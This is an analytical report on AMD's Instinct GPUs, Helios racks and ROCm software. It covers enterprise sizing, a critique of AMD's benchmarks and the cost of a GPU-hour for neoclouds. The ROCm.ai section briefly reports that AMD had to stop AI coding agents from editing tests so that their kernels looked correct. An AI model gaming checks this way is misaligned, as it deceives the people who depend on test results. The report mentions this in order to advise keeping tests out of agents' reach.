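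AMD published delivered speeds for the MI350P as well as theoretical peaks, which chipmakers rarely do. StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI350P* lists 2,299 teraFLOPS delivered at 4-bit precision, about half the peak of 4,600. Delivered memory bandwidth is much closer to its peak, at 3.6 TB/s compared with 4.0 TB/s.

The card's main weakness is its slow PCIe connection to other GPUs. Eight cards have 1,152 GB of memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at 4-bit precision, but ServeTheHome considers them better suited to running eight separate models than one large one.

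A benchmark by Liqid, which makes equipment for sharing GPUs, fits this advice. According to EconoTimes' *AMD, Liqid Announce Shared MI350P System for On-Premises AI Research* (2026), one card produced 4,653 tokens a second with a model of about 7 billion parameters, and 20 cards produced about 89,000, or 96% of perfect scaling. Each card can hold a whole model of this size, so the cards hardly need to communicate, and the result doesn't show how well they would perform with a large model split across them.

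Companies that run their servers on Windows may have to wait for MI350P support. Microsoft wrote in November that AMD had developed a driver, but still described the support as upcoming (*Expanding AI silicon capabilities on Windows Server with AMD*, 2026).

An eight-GPU server is the better choice for a model that needs several GPUs at once. A 30-kilowatt rack can hold only one MI355X server. A company with air cooling can buy the MI350X version instead, which has the same memory and about 8% less peak speed at 16-bit precision. ServeTheHome puts a server of that class at 11 kilowatts, so two would fit in the same rack.

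Few enterprises have a building that can house Helios. Renting from a cloud provider avoids this problem, but not every provider offers every AMD chip. Shan and colleagues report that Microsoft skipped the MI355X, and they expect OpenAI to be the main user of Microsoft's Helios racks. Smaller Azure customers therefore may not be able to rent one.

### A company serving a 70-billion-parameter model

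Suppose a company with 2,000 employees wants its own assistant and chooses Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. At the busiest moment, 5% of the staff are waiting for an answer, so the system must handle 100 requests at once. Each request includes about 8,000 tokens of documents and conversation.

At 8-bit precision, the model takes up 70 GB. Each of its 80 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token in the KV cache. At one byte per number, that is about 164 KB per token across all layers, so an 8,000-token request needs 1.3 GB. If the company sets aside 10 GB of an MI350P's memory for other uses, 64 GB remain for caches after the model is loaded, enough for 48 such requests.

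Three cards, each with its own copy of the model, can handle all 100 users. For every token, a card has to read the 70 GB model and about 45 GB of caches, which takes at least 32 milliseconds at 3.6 TB/s. Each user gets at most 31 tokens a second, which is much faster than most people read. A fourth card could replace one that fails, and the server would need perhaps 4 kilowatts.

| Hardware | Requests that fit in memory | Share used by 100 requests |
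|---|---|---|
| Three MI350P cards | 144 | 69% |
| One MI355X | 158 | 63% |
| Eight MI355X GPUs | About 1,270 | 8% |
| Helios rack | About 19,300 | 0.5% |

By this measure, a company would need almost 390,000 employees to fill a Helios rack. Real capacity also depends on computing speed and on how long users will wait, but no reasonable adjustment for these factors would make the rack's 72 GPUs suitable for 2,000 people. A rack makes sense for a cloud provider, or for an enterprise that runs a very large model for many thousands of simultaneous users.

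The best options here are buying MI350P cards or renting one or two GPUs. Buying suits a company that must keep its documents on site and will use the assistant for years. Renting is better for a trial or for a company that doesn't yet know how many employees will use the assistant. If the staff work 40 hours a week, purchased cards sit mostly idle for the other 128 hours unless the company finds overnight work for them, such as summarising documents.

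Kimi K3, a much larger open model from Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 1.4 TB of memory at 4-bit precision. That is too much for eight MI350P cards, but it fits in an eight-GPU MI355X server with 0.9 TB left for caches.

Maximum model sizes in product announcements need a similar calculation. Microsoft writes that one MI350P can run a model with up to 260 billion parameters. At 4-bit precision, a model that size takes up 130 of the card's 144 GB, leaving little room for users' caches. EconoTimes gives a more practical limit of about 120 billion.

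### Up to 4.2 times more tokens per second per dollar

In its July launch release, AMD claimed that the MI350P delivers up to 4.2 times more tokens per second per dollar than "the competition". The test used the same Llama model, with 1,024 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. AMD measured nine levels of demand, from 1 to 512 simultaneous requests, and reported the highest ratio.

The footnote doesn't make clear which Nvidia card the MI350P beat by that margin. It begins with a comparison to the H200 NVL, then gives a price and a full hardware description only for a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. The RTX is more likely, because the H200 NVL has almost as much memory as the MI350P and about 20% more bandwidth. AMD could hardly beat the H200 NVL fourfold unless the H200 server cost far more.

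AMD estimated the price of its own server at $327,238 and took the Nvidia server's list price of $265,928 from a manufacturer's website. On these prices, the AMD server costs 23% more. If the 4.2 figure refers to the RTX, each AMD card must have been about 5.2 times as fast (4.2 × 1.23).

That is believable when demand is high. An RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of memory, so the model leaves 26 GB for caches, compared with 74 GB on the MI350P. It also reads memory at about 1.6 TB/s, while the MI350P reads at 4 TB/s, so it serves fewer users at a time and takes longer to generate each token. With a single user, cache space hardly matters, and the difference in bandwidth suggests that the MI350P would lead by about 2.5 times, or twice as many tokens per dollar. The footnote doesn't give the results for each level, so a buyer can't check this estimate.

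Twice the output per dollar would still be a good reason to buy the card. But the company in the example would have 33 or 34 requests on each card, between the two extremes, and its requests are longer than AMD's. It should ask for a binding price and for results with that many requests per card. If the server cost 10% more than AMD estimated, even the best case would fall from 4.2 to 3.8. The calculation also leaves out electricity and the engineers' time.

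### What ROCm does and what runs on it

ROCm includes the driver, the compiler, and libraries for common calculations and for communication between GPUs. It also includes the HIP programming language, but most companies never write HIP code. They use PyTorch to build or train a model and vLLM or SGLang to serve it, and these programs call ROCm for them.

For the example company, switching from Nvidia to AMD could therefore mean little more than downloading a different package, since AMD's *ROCm 10.0* offers ready-made vLLM packages for its Instinct GPUs. The August release also narrows gaps with Nvidia's communication libraries, which matter more for large clusters.

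Shan and colleagues, who use AMD's ROCm software every day and report more bugs in it than anyone else, no longer consider it broken. They found clear improvements in documentation, support for new models and speed on a single server. Combining several advanced techniques across many servers still failed for some models. AMD's software is therefore more mature for an enterprise that uses only one server.

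A supported setup can still have serious problems. In one setup with DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on a maths test fell from about 94% to 80% when exactly 64 requests ran at once. AMD attributed the drop to rounding in unusual cases and declined to prioritise a fix. An earlier version of the fault had produced fluent but wrong answers until AMD fixed it in June. A company should therefore test the system's accuracy as well as its speed at the levels of demand it expects.

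### How AMD and Nvidia compare in independent tests

Results vary widely by model. In their coding-agent benchmark, Quilici and colleagues found that the MI355X came close to Nvidia's B200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. On GLM 5.3, another open model, Nvidia was up to five times as cost-efficient at 150 tokens a second per user. On Qwen3.5, Nvidia's performance was more than 20 times that of AMD at 90 tokens a second.

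Close rankings can also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that the MI355X running SGLang matched the B200 running vLLM on performance per dollar until 21 August, when improvements to vLLM put the B200 ahead. The B200 running SGLang was already ahead of the MI355X.

AMD compares better with Nvidia on cost when users can accept slower output. Running GLM-5 at 18 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis measured a cost of $0.22 per million tokens on AMD's MI355X and $0.30 on Nvidia's B200. Above about 90 tokens a second, the B200 was cheaper. A company that serves people who read the answers may therefore find AMD cheaper, while one that runs fast coding agents has more reason to choose Nvidia.

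ATOM, AMD's own serving program, is often faster than vLLM on AMD GPUs. It beat some of Nvidia's best results on GLM 5.3, but Quilici and colleagues found that few AI labs would use it in production because it lacks too many features. Buyers should check which serving program produced any result AMD shows them.

### Where leaving CUDA still costs work

Companies with their own CUDA code have more work to do, though getting the code to run is often the easy part. *Extending the reach of real-space real-time TDDFT* (2026) describes porting Octopus, a physics program, to AMD. Its developers mostly used short definitions that replace CUDA commands with their HIP equivalents, and needed few other changes.

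Making the code fast can take much longer. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's, up to the MI355X, use groups of 64. When threads in a group need to do different things, some must wait, so a larger group can waste more time. *Bridging the Vendor Gap* (Osborne, Naumchyk and colleagues, 2026) found that directly converted code for irregular particle-physics data ran 5 to 10 times slower on AMD. It reports that reading memory in larger blocks, simplifying loops and splitting some kernels in two recovered the loss. The tests used the older MI210, and the published measurements compare it with CPUs rather than Nvidia GPUs, so the size of the recovery is less certain than the slowdown.

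Meta provides the best evidence that a large system can switch to AMD. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026) describes how Meta trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of MI350X GPUs. Tuning the code and adapting the models made training up to 1.5 times faster than a direct conversion. On average, the MI350X then reached 101% of the B200's output.

That average doesn't adjust for a difference in power. Meta ran the AMD chips at up to 1,000 watts each and the Nvidia chips at up to 750, below the 1,000 watts that the B200 normally uses. The paper has more than 50 authors, some of them from AMD. An ordinary enterprise can't assemble a team like that, but it can use the improvements Meta and AMD contributed to PyTorch and ROCm.

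AI agents are making these conversions cheaper. At Meta, agents compile the code, read the error messages and revise it until it works. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an agent moved a climate program from Fortran to a system that supports both AMD and Nvidia chips. Adjusted for memory bandwidth, the AMD version reached about 70% of the Nvidia version's speed. It still used settings chosen for CUDA, so further tuning might close some of the gap.

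The move to Helios may require a second round of tuning. The MI455X uses different instructions from the MI355X and runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's GPUs do. A company that uses only PyTorch and vLLM can leave this work to AMD and the open-source projects. A company that has tuned its own kernels for the MI355X should budget for retuning them.

### What ROCm.ai adds

ROCm.ai, which became generally available with ROCm 10 in August, has three parts. AMD Skills gives coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex instructions for AMD hardware. The ROCm CLI installs software, starts models and finds faults, though AMD still labelled it a preview. Hyperloom measures a running model, looks for the slowest steps, rewrites them and checks that the result is faster and correct.

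In an example from AMD's *ROCm.AI*, an engineer asks an assistant to "Serve Qwen 3.6 27B on my AMD Instinct GPU", and the assistant checks the machine, chooses the software and starts the model. This should help a company with no AMD specialist. However, AMD's August description of Hyperloom listed the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X but not the MI350P, the card such a company is most likely to buy.

AMD reports that ROCm.ai makes inference 3.3 times faster on average than ROCm 7, and training 2.4 times faster. According to the inference footnote, AMD also changed the inference software in addition to adding an AI assistant. It moved from vLLM 0.16 to 0.22 for Kimi K2.5 and replaced SGLang with ATOM for GLM-5. A company that already keeps its software up to date should expect a smaller gain.

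Shan and colleagues found a more modest result in the records of GEAK, the part of Hyperloom that writes kernels. One rewrite made a model 21.8% faster overall on the MI355X. They also found that AMD had to stop agents from editing the tests to make their own code look correct. Companies that let an agent tune their software should likewise keep the tests where the agent can't change them.

### System integrators

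Lisa Su told CRN after her keynote that AMD wants enterprises to be able to deploy easily, and that "System integrators are a big piece of that." A system integrator chooses, installs and connects equipment from several makers for a customer. AMD has more than 100 partners in North America, including World Wide Technology, which is one of the largest American integrators and also belongs to AMD's robotics network.

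For the company with 2,000 employees, an integrator could check whether the server room can power and cool four cards, then install them. It could also connect the assistant to the company's documents and access rules, and train staff to update it. Derek Dicker said in SiliconANGLE's *AI infrastructure buildout drives AMD rack-scale strategy* (2026) that enterprises come to AMD asking for a business outcome rather than a CPU.

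Chris Bogan of Mark III Systems, a Houston firm that sells IBM and AMD equipment, told CRN that customers want help matching components to their work. Such advice is valuable when the options range from a single card to a rack, but integrators often earn money on the hardware they recommend. A customer can reduce this conflict of interest by paying for the assessment separately and buying the hardware only if it passes a test with the customer's own model. Nobody at the event gave figures for how much time or money AMD's integrators save.

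### AT&T

The American telephone company AT&T was AMD's main enterprise example in July. AMD says AT&T is deploying AI on AMD technology in the cloud, in its own data centres and in air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks. AT&T also uses Instinct GPUs and ROCm for OTel 2.0, an open telecoms model. CRN reports that AMD, AT&T and Microsoft developed the model to interpret network data and technical standards and help operators find faults.

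AT&T's example shows that an enterprise can combine several ways of adopting AMD systems. A telephone company might rent GPUs to train a model, then run it on isolated machines if network data must not leave the site. AMD didn't publish the number of GPUs, the cost or a comparison with AT&T's earlier systems, so other companies can't use the example to estimate their savings. AT&T also has far more engineers than most companies.

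### How open the stack is

AMD calls its whole platform open, but some layers deserve the word more than others.

| Layer | Public standard or open source | Dependence on one supplier | What a customer could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and serving software | Open models, PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang | Little | Almost any part |
| GPU software | ROCm's compiler and most kernels | AMD does most of the maintenance | Individual kernels and libraries |
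| GPU | PCIe for cards, a public format for MI355X modules | AMD designs the chip | The card, or the whole server |
| CPU | The x86 instruction set, shared with Intel | AMD's socket and circuit board | The server |
| Scale-up network | UALink and Ethernet | Broadcom makes the only suitable switch | Nothing yet |
| Scale-out network | Ultra Ethernet | AMD's network card in Helios | Switches from other makers |
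| Rack | Open Rack Wide | Parts from different builders may not fit together | The builder, before purchase |

The software is the most useful open layer for an ordinary enterprise. Its engineers can read ROCm's code, fix faults themselves, or have an AI agent look for them. Shan and colleagues think this gives AMD an advantage as agents write more software. Open projects can also let AMD and Nvidia work together. In June, AMD's support code was merged into NIXL, an Nvidia-led library that moves KV caches between servers, after Nvidia engineers had reviewed it.

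AMD also promotes its software as free of licence fees, according to Manila Bulletin's *AMD launches Instinct MI350P PCIe GPUs* (2026). This saves money for a company that would otherwise pay for Nvidia's enterprise software, but not for one that uses only vLLM and PyTorch, which are also free on Nvidia's GPUs.

Openness mostly helps rack buyers before the purchase, when builders have to compete for the order. The company with four MI350P cards can change suppliers much more easily after buying. If it switches to Nvidia, it can keep its model, its documents, most of its software and perhaps the server.

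## What Helios means for neocloud finances and supply

A neocloud usually buys its GPUs with borrowed money and repays the loan from rent. Buying Helios makes sense if customers will pay more for a GPU-hour than it costs to provide, and if the racks arrive while rents are still high enough.

### What a GPU-hour costs

A press estimate in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse With MI455X* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the price of a rack at $5 million to $5.5 million. Supermicro, HPE and other builders set the actual prices, and the largest customers can probably negotiate discounts.

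At $5.25 million, the rack costs about $72,900 for each of its 72 GPUs, including their share of the CPUs, cables and cooling. Over four years (35,040 hours), that is $2.08 per GPU-hour if customers rent every GPU all the time. At 70% use, it rises to $2.97 because the same cost is spread over fewer rented hours.

The estimate is consistent with the cost of AMD's previous generation. Crusoe's planned MI355X purchase works out to about $38,000 per GPU, including a share of the rest of the server. By this estimate, a Helios GPU would cost 1.9 times as much. AMD's claims about speed and cost per token imply the same ratio between the two chips' hourly costs.

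Hyperscalers may pay much less than neoclouds for Helios. In *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*, Morgan (2026) estimated that Microsoft's Helios order covers hundreds of thousands of GPUs and is worth $5 billion to $10 billion. Even 200,000 GPUs for $10 billion would cost only $50,000 each, or $3.6 million per rack. Either Microsoft got a large discount or one of Morgan's estimates is off. If the discount is real, a neocloud that pays $5.25 million per rack spends 65 cents more per GPU-hour on hardware than Microsoft does.

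The lease that TensorWave and Fermi agreed to and later abandoned implies a building rent of roughly $1.95 million a year per megawatt. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reports that Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling equipment, has published a design for 246-kilowatt Helios racks. Adding 20% for cooling and electrical losses brings the total to 295 kilowatts per rack. At the lease's rate, space for one rack costs about $576,000 a year.

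The staffing estimate is based on TensorWave's plan to employ more than 1,000 people. If they cost $200,000 each per year and run 130,000 GPUs, they add 18 cents per GPU-hour. The interest rate below is the roughly 6% reported for Crusoe's AMD-backed loan, applied to the whole price of the rack. The electricity price is an assumption, and so is treating electricity as separate from the building's rent.

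| Cost | Basis | Per GPU-hour at full use |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | $5.25 million over four years | $2.08 |
| Interest | 6%, repaid in four equal annual payments | $0.32 |
| Building | $1.95 million per megawatt per year | $0.91 |
| Electricity | 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.33 |
| Staff | 1,000 people for 130,000 GPUs | $0.18 |
| Total | | $3.82 |

At 70% use, the total is $5.46 per rented hour. Idle GPUs use less electricity, but that could save at most 14 cents. The table also leaves out storage, the switches between racks, repairs and insurance. If the extra equipment added 10% to the rack's price, the cost at full use would rise by 24 cents.

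### Use, lifetime and interest

The result changes a lot with the assumptions. In this table, the costs of the building, electricity and staff stay the same:

| Life of the rack and loan | Interest rate | Cost at full use | Cost at 70% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% | $4.77 | $6.81 |
| 4 years | 10% | $4.05 | $5.78 |
| 4 years | 6% | $3.82 | $5.46 |
| 6 years | 10% | $3.33 | $4.76 |
| 6 years | 6% | $3.11 | $4.45 |

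Keeping the GPUs rented matters most. With a four-year loan at 6%, a drop in use from 100% to 70% adds $1.64 per hour. Raising the interest rate from 6% to 10% adds only 23 cents at full use. AMD's promise to rent GPUs back from Crusoe is therefore worth more as protection against idle GPUs than as a way to borrow at a lower rate.

A rack's useful life depends mostly on when something better comes out. Lisa Su plans a new Helios-class system every year, according to Fierce Network, so a rack installed in early 2027 could have a successor within months. The old rack would still work, but customers would pay less for it.

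The MI355X may soon face this problem. On the same assumptions, and at about 17 kilowatts per eight-GPU server, it costs roughly $2.21 per GPU-hour. The MI455X has 2.9 times its memory bandwidth. If it also produces 2.9 times as many tokens and rents for $3.82, an MI355X must rent for about $1.32 to offer the same value. At that price, its owner would cover electricity and staff but not the full cost of the GPU. As long as Helios is scarce, customers who can't get it will pay more than $1.32 for the older chip. TensorWave and Crusoe own many MI355X GPUs, so they benefit from the shortage even though it delays their access to new racks.

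### Rents and loan payments

Rents for Helios are hard to compare with these costs because the large contracts are private. Converge Digest's *Vultr Expands AI Cloud with AMD Helios* gives no price for the capacity that Vultr, an independent cloud company, is selling in advance. A cloud company can still calculate how far rents could fall before it loses money.

Suppose a neocloud rents out its GPUs 90% of the time for $5.50 an hour, a made-up price. It earns $4.95 per installed GPU-hour and spends $3.82, which leaves about $710,000 a year per rack. If the price fell 23%, to $4.24, the profit would disappear.

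At $3.00, the cloud would earn $2.70 per installed GPU-hour. After paying for the building, electricity and staff, it would have only $1.28 left for loan payments of $2.40. It would need to find the rest elsewhere or renegotiate the loan.

If the cloud switched off the racks, it would still owe the loan and the building's rent. It would save little more than the 33 cents for electricity, so it makes sense to keep renting out the GPUs at almost any price above that. If many clouds did the same, rental prices could stay below the full cost of a GPU-hour for a long time. A lender who repossessed the racks would have the same reason to keep them running.

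### Who gets the racks first

Neoclouds are competing for Helios with some of the world's largest buyers of computing. In July, Morgan wrote that AMD and Nvidia had already sold every GPU and CPU they could make for the rest of 2026.

OpenAI's agreement, which AMD (2025) announced in October of that year, covers 6 gigawatts over several generations of GPUs. AMD (2026) announced an agreement of up to the same size with Meta in February, and one with Anthropic followed in July. The known Helios orders and plans vary widely in size:

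| Customer | Announced amount | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 |
| Meta | Up to 6 gigawatts | First shipments in the second half of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts | First half of 2027 |
| Microsoft | Undisclosed | First racks online by early November 2026 |
| Oracle | 50,000 GPUs | Third quarter of 2026 |
| TensorWave | 457 megawatts, all for OpenAI | First half of 2027 |
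| Vultr | Undisclosed | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

One gigawatt would power about 3,400 to 4,100 Helios racks, depending on whether it also has to cover cooling and losses. At the rack price estimated in the press, those racks would cost $18 billion to $21 billion. The racks for TensorWave's contract would cost around $9 billion to $10 billion, roughly 20 times what the company has raised in total.

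The first gigawatts for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic could take up most of AMD's output in 2027. On AMD's November earnings call, an analyst asked about roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). If all three customers installed their first gigawatt that year, nothing would be left for other buyers. Some of that capacity will probably arrive in 2026 or 2028 instead, but a neocloud without a firm order shouldn't count on getting many racks in 2027.

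However, some of OpenAI's racks will go to neoclouds. AMD (2026) wrote that OpenAI will bring Helios online through "multiple deployment partners", and TensorWave is one company that will run racks for OpenAI. These partners can get racks much sooner than if they ordered alone, but this doesn't help smaller companies looking for Helios capacity.

Vultr is more useful to those companies. It was taking pre-orders, with the first customer deployments planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 and reservations available through 2028. Pre-orders also help Vultr estimate demand before it buys more racks. How much protection they provide depends on whether customers have to pay if they cancel.

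AMD's financial agreements favour the biggest buyers. OpenAI and Meta can each acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as their deployments grow, starting with the first gigawatt. This gives both companies an extra reason to press AMD for racks.

The agreement also works like a discount for OpenAI, which can buy the shares for one cent each. If an AMD share were worth $200, another made-up price, the 160 million shares would be worth $32 billion, or $5.3 billion for each of the six gigawatts. That is 25 to 30% of the estimated price of a gigawatt of Helios racks. OpenAI gets the full benefit only if it completes the deployments and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. A neocloud that pays cash for a few hundred racks gets no comparable benefit.

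### The $5 billion between AMD and Anthropic

AMD wrote that it had committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, in an announcement that includes statements from both companies' executives. NAND Research therefore had the direction of the investment right, and CRN had it wrong. Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* also noted that the investment runs in the opposite direction to the OpenAI share agreement.

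As with TensorWave, AMD is giving a customer money that could help pay for AMD's own products. At the press estimate of the price per rack, $5 billion would buy about 950 racks, roughly a quarter of those needed for Anthropic's first gigawatt. The announced terms don't require Anthropic to spend the investment on racks, and even if it did, most of the money for 2 gigawatts would have to come from elsewhere.

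AMD also invested $1 billion in Meta's latest share offering, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*. That is small compared with the cost of 6 gigawatts of GPUs, so it is little evidence of whether Meta could afford them without AMD's money.

### What had shipped by early December 2026

Helios was in full production in July, and AMD planned the first main shipments for the end of the third quarter and a ramp in the fourth, according to Converge Digest's *AMD Puts Helios Into Production as AI Reshapes Data Centers* (2026). Fierce Network reported that OpenAI had already been running its models on Helios racks for three months, so AMD must have provided some systems earlier.

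AMD appears to have met its first target. On 3 November, Su told analysts that AMD had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" in the third quarter. According to Kovar, she also said that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online and that customers were running their latest models on them.

A company can run a model without using it to serve the public. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Meta was testing early systems. Wheatley wrote that Meta's first "Helion" racks were already running in late October. Wheatley probably meant Helios, because AMD didn't expect to start shipping its Helion CPU racks until the fourth quarter. Both reports could be true if Meta had switched on its first racks but was still checking how well they handled its work.

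Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reports that AMD expected revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $13.4 billion in the third. If the whole $3.6 billion increase came from Helios racks at $5.25 million each, AMD would sell about 690 more racks than in the third quarter, which would draw at most a fifth of a gigawatt. The real number could be higher, because AMD receives only part of the price of a rack and Helios may replace sales of older GPUs. Even twice as many racks would draw far less than a gigawatt.

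Su expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro began shipping their versions. Supermicro and HPE had apparently started shipping by early December. These companies matter to neoclouds because smaller clouds usually buy complete racks from builders like these.

Su's November list of customers with running racks didn't include a neocloud. Vultr's first deployments were due by the end of December, and TensorWave's first racks for OpenAI were not due until 2027. By early December, a few very large customers had Helios running, while most neoclouds were still waiting for it.

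### More supply and some bargaining power

AMD's best argument to neoclouds is that it gives them a second source of racks that major AI companies want to use. Having that second source helped TensorWave, which faced less competition for AMD's GPUs than it would have for Nvidia's and has now won OpenAI as a customer.

Supply should grow quickly. In August, Su said AMD had enough chips, memory and other components to meet its 2027 commitments, with a little to spare (Morgan, 2026, *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*). By November, customers had expanded their plans and AMD had secured more components.

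Even so, supply remained tight. According to Eastmoney's summary, AMD's management acknowledged that demand exceeded supply, while Wheatley reported that Su was not worried about meeting demand. Both accounts could be right if AMD can deliver what it has promised but customers would buy more.

The shortage of buildings could help some neoclouds. Su told analysts that AMD knows "which data centers and which locations" its GPUs are going to, because it plans deliveries with its customers. If a large customer's building is late, AMD has a reason to send the racks to a cloud with power and cooling ready. Crusoe, which builds its own data centres, could benefit if it orders Helios.

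Major AI companies' growing use of AMD hardware should also help neoclouds find tenants. Anthropic's Tom Brown said one engineer connected an MI355X rack to Claude, told Claude to get it working and left for the weekend. According to Fierce Network, Brown said the performance of Anthropic's leading model kept rising over those days, and Su said Anthropic had declined AMD's offer of engineering help. If other companies can move their software as easily, they have less reason to insist on Nvidia. However, Anthropic has unusually skilled engineers, and the test used a much smaller system than Helios.

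The effect on prices will probably take longer. If the threat of buying Helios persuaded Nvidia to take 10% off a similarly priced rack, a neocloud would save about 24 cents per GPU-hour, including interest. Borrowing at 6% instead of 10% would save about as much. But neither chipmaker has much reason to cut prices while it can sell everything it makes, and rising memory costs put pressure on AMD's margins.

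Morgan expects the competition to become a price war eventually. Until then, a neocloud is probably better off bargaining for an earlier delivery date or help with a loan than for a lower price. AMD wants more clouds to use its GPUs and has already offered Crusoe help with a loan.

### What could go wrong

The investments that increase GPU supply could also lower GPU rental prices. AMD expects its data-centre revenue to more than double in 2027, and much of the new capacity will go to companies that already rent GPUs. If OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft install enough of their own racks, they may not renew their contracts with neoclouds such as Crusoe, and the GPUs they had rented would return to the market while new ones are still arriving.

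Demand may grow fast enough to prevent this. AMD estimates that the market for AI accelerators and related systems could reach $1.4 trillion by 2030. A year earlier, it had forecast $500 billion by 2028. Fierce Network cautions that the newer estimate comes from a seller, at a time when suppliers are financing some of their own customers. Unmet demand in November 2026 is better evidence, but it doesn't show what customers will pay in 2028, when a four-year loan on a new Helios rack would still have years left.

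Large buyers could also delay a neocloud's racks. If it has already leased a building and the racks arrive six months late, it pays about $288,000 in rent for each empty rack space, or more than 5% of the price of a rack, while earning nothing from it. The delay also leaves less time before the MI500 generation arrives and lowers what customers will pay for the older racks. A neocloud should therefore try to have its lease start when the racks arrive, or ask the supplier to share the cost of a delay.

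A neocloud that needs AMD's guarantee to borrow also depends on AMD's finances. S&P Global (2026) reported in August that analysts had cut their forecast of AMD's 2026 free cash flow (the money left after paying for operations and investments) by 13.8% and raised their forecast of its capital spending by 84.2%. AMD is still very profitable and can afford its existing promises, but it may become more selective about new ones. A cloud that plans to grow with guaranteed loans should check whether it could still pay 10% interest.

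Overall, AMD's offer is good for a neocloud that signs a long contract with a reliable tenant before buying the racks. TensorWave's six-year contract with OpenAI is longer than the four-year loan in the example, and could protect TensorWave from falling rents if OpenAI has to pay whether or not it uses the GPUs. But TensorWave would depend heavily on one customer.

A neocloud that buys Helios racks before finding tenants takes a much bigger risk. It may pay more per rack than a hyperscaler, receive the racks later and have to compete with the next generation of hardware before it has repaid its loan. At 70% use and 10% interest, it would need $5.78 per GPU-hour to cover the costs counted here. It would be safer to start with a small order and add racks only as customers commit to renting them.
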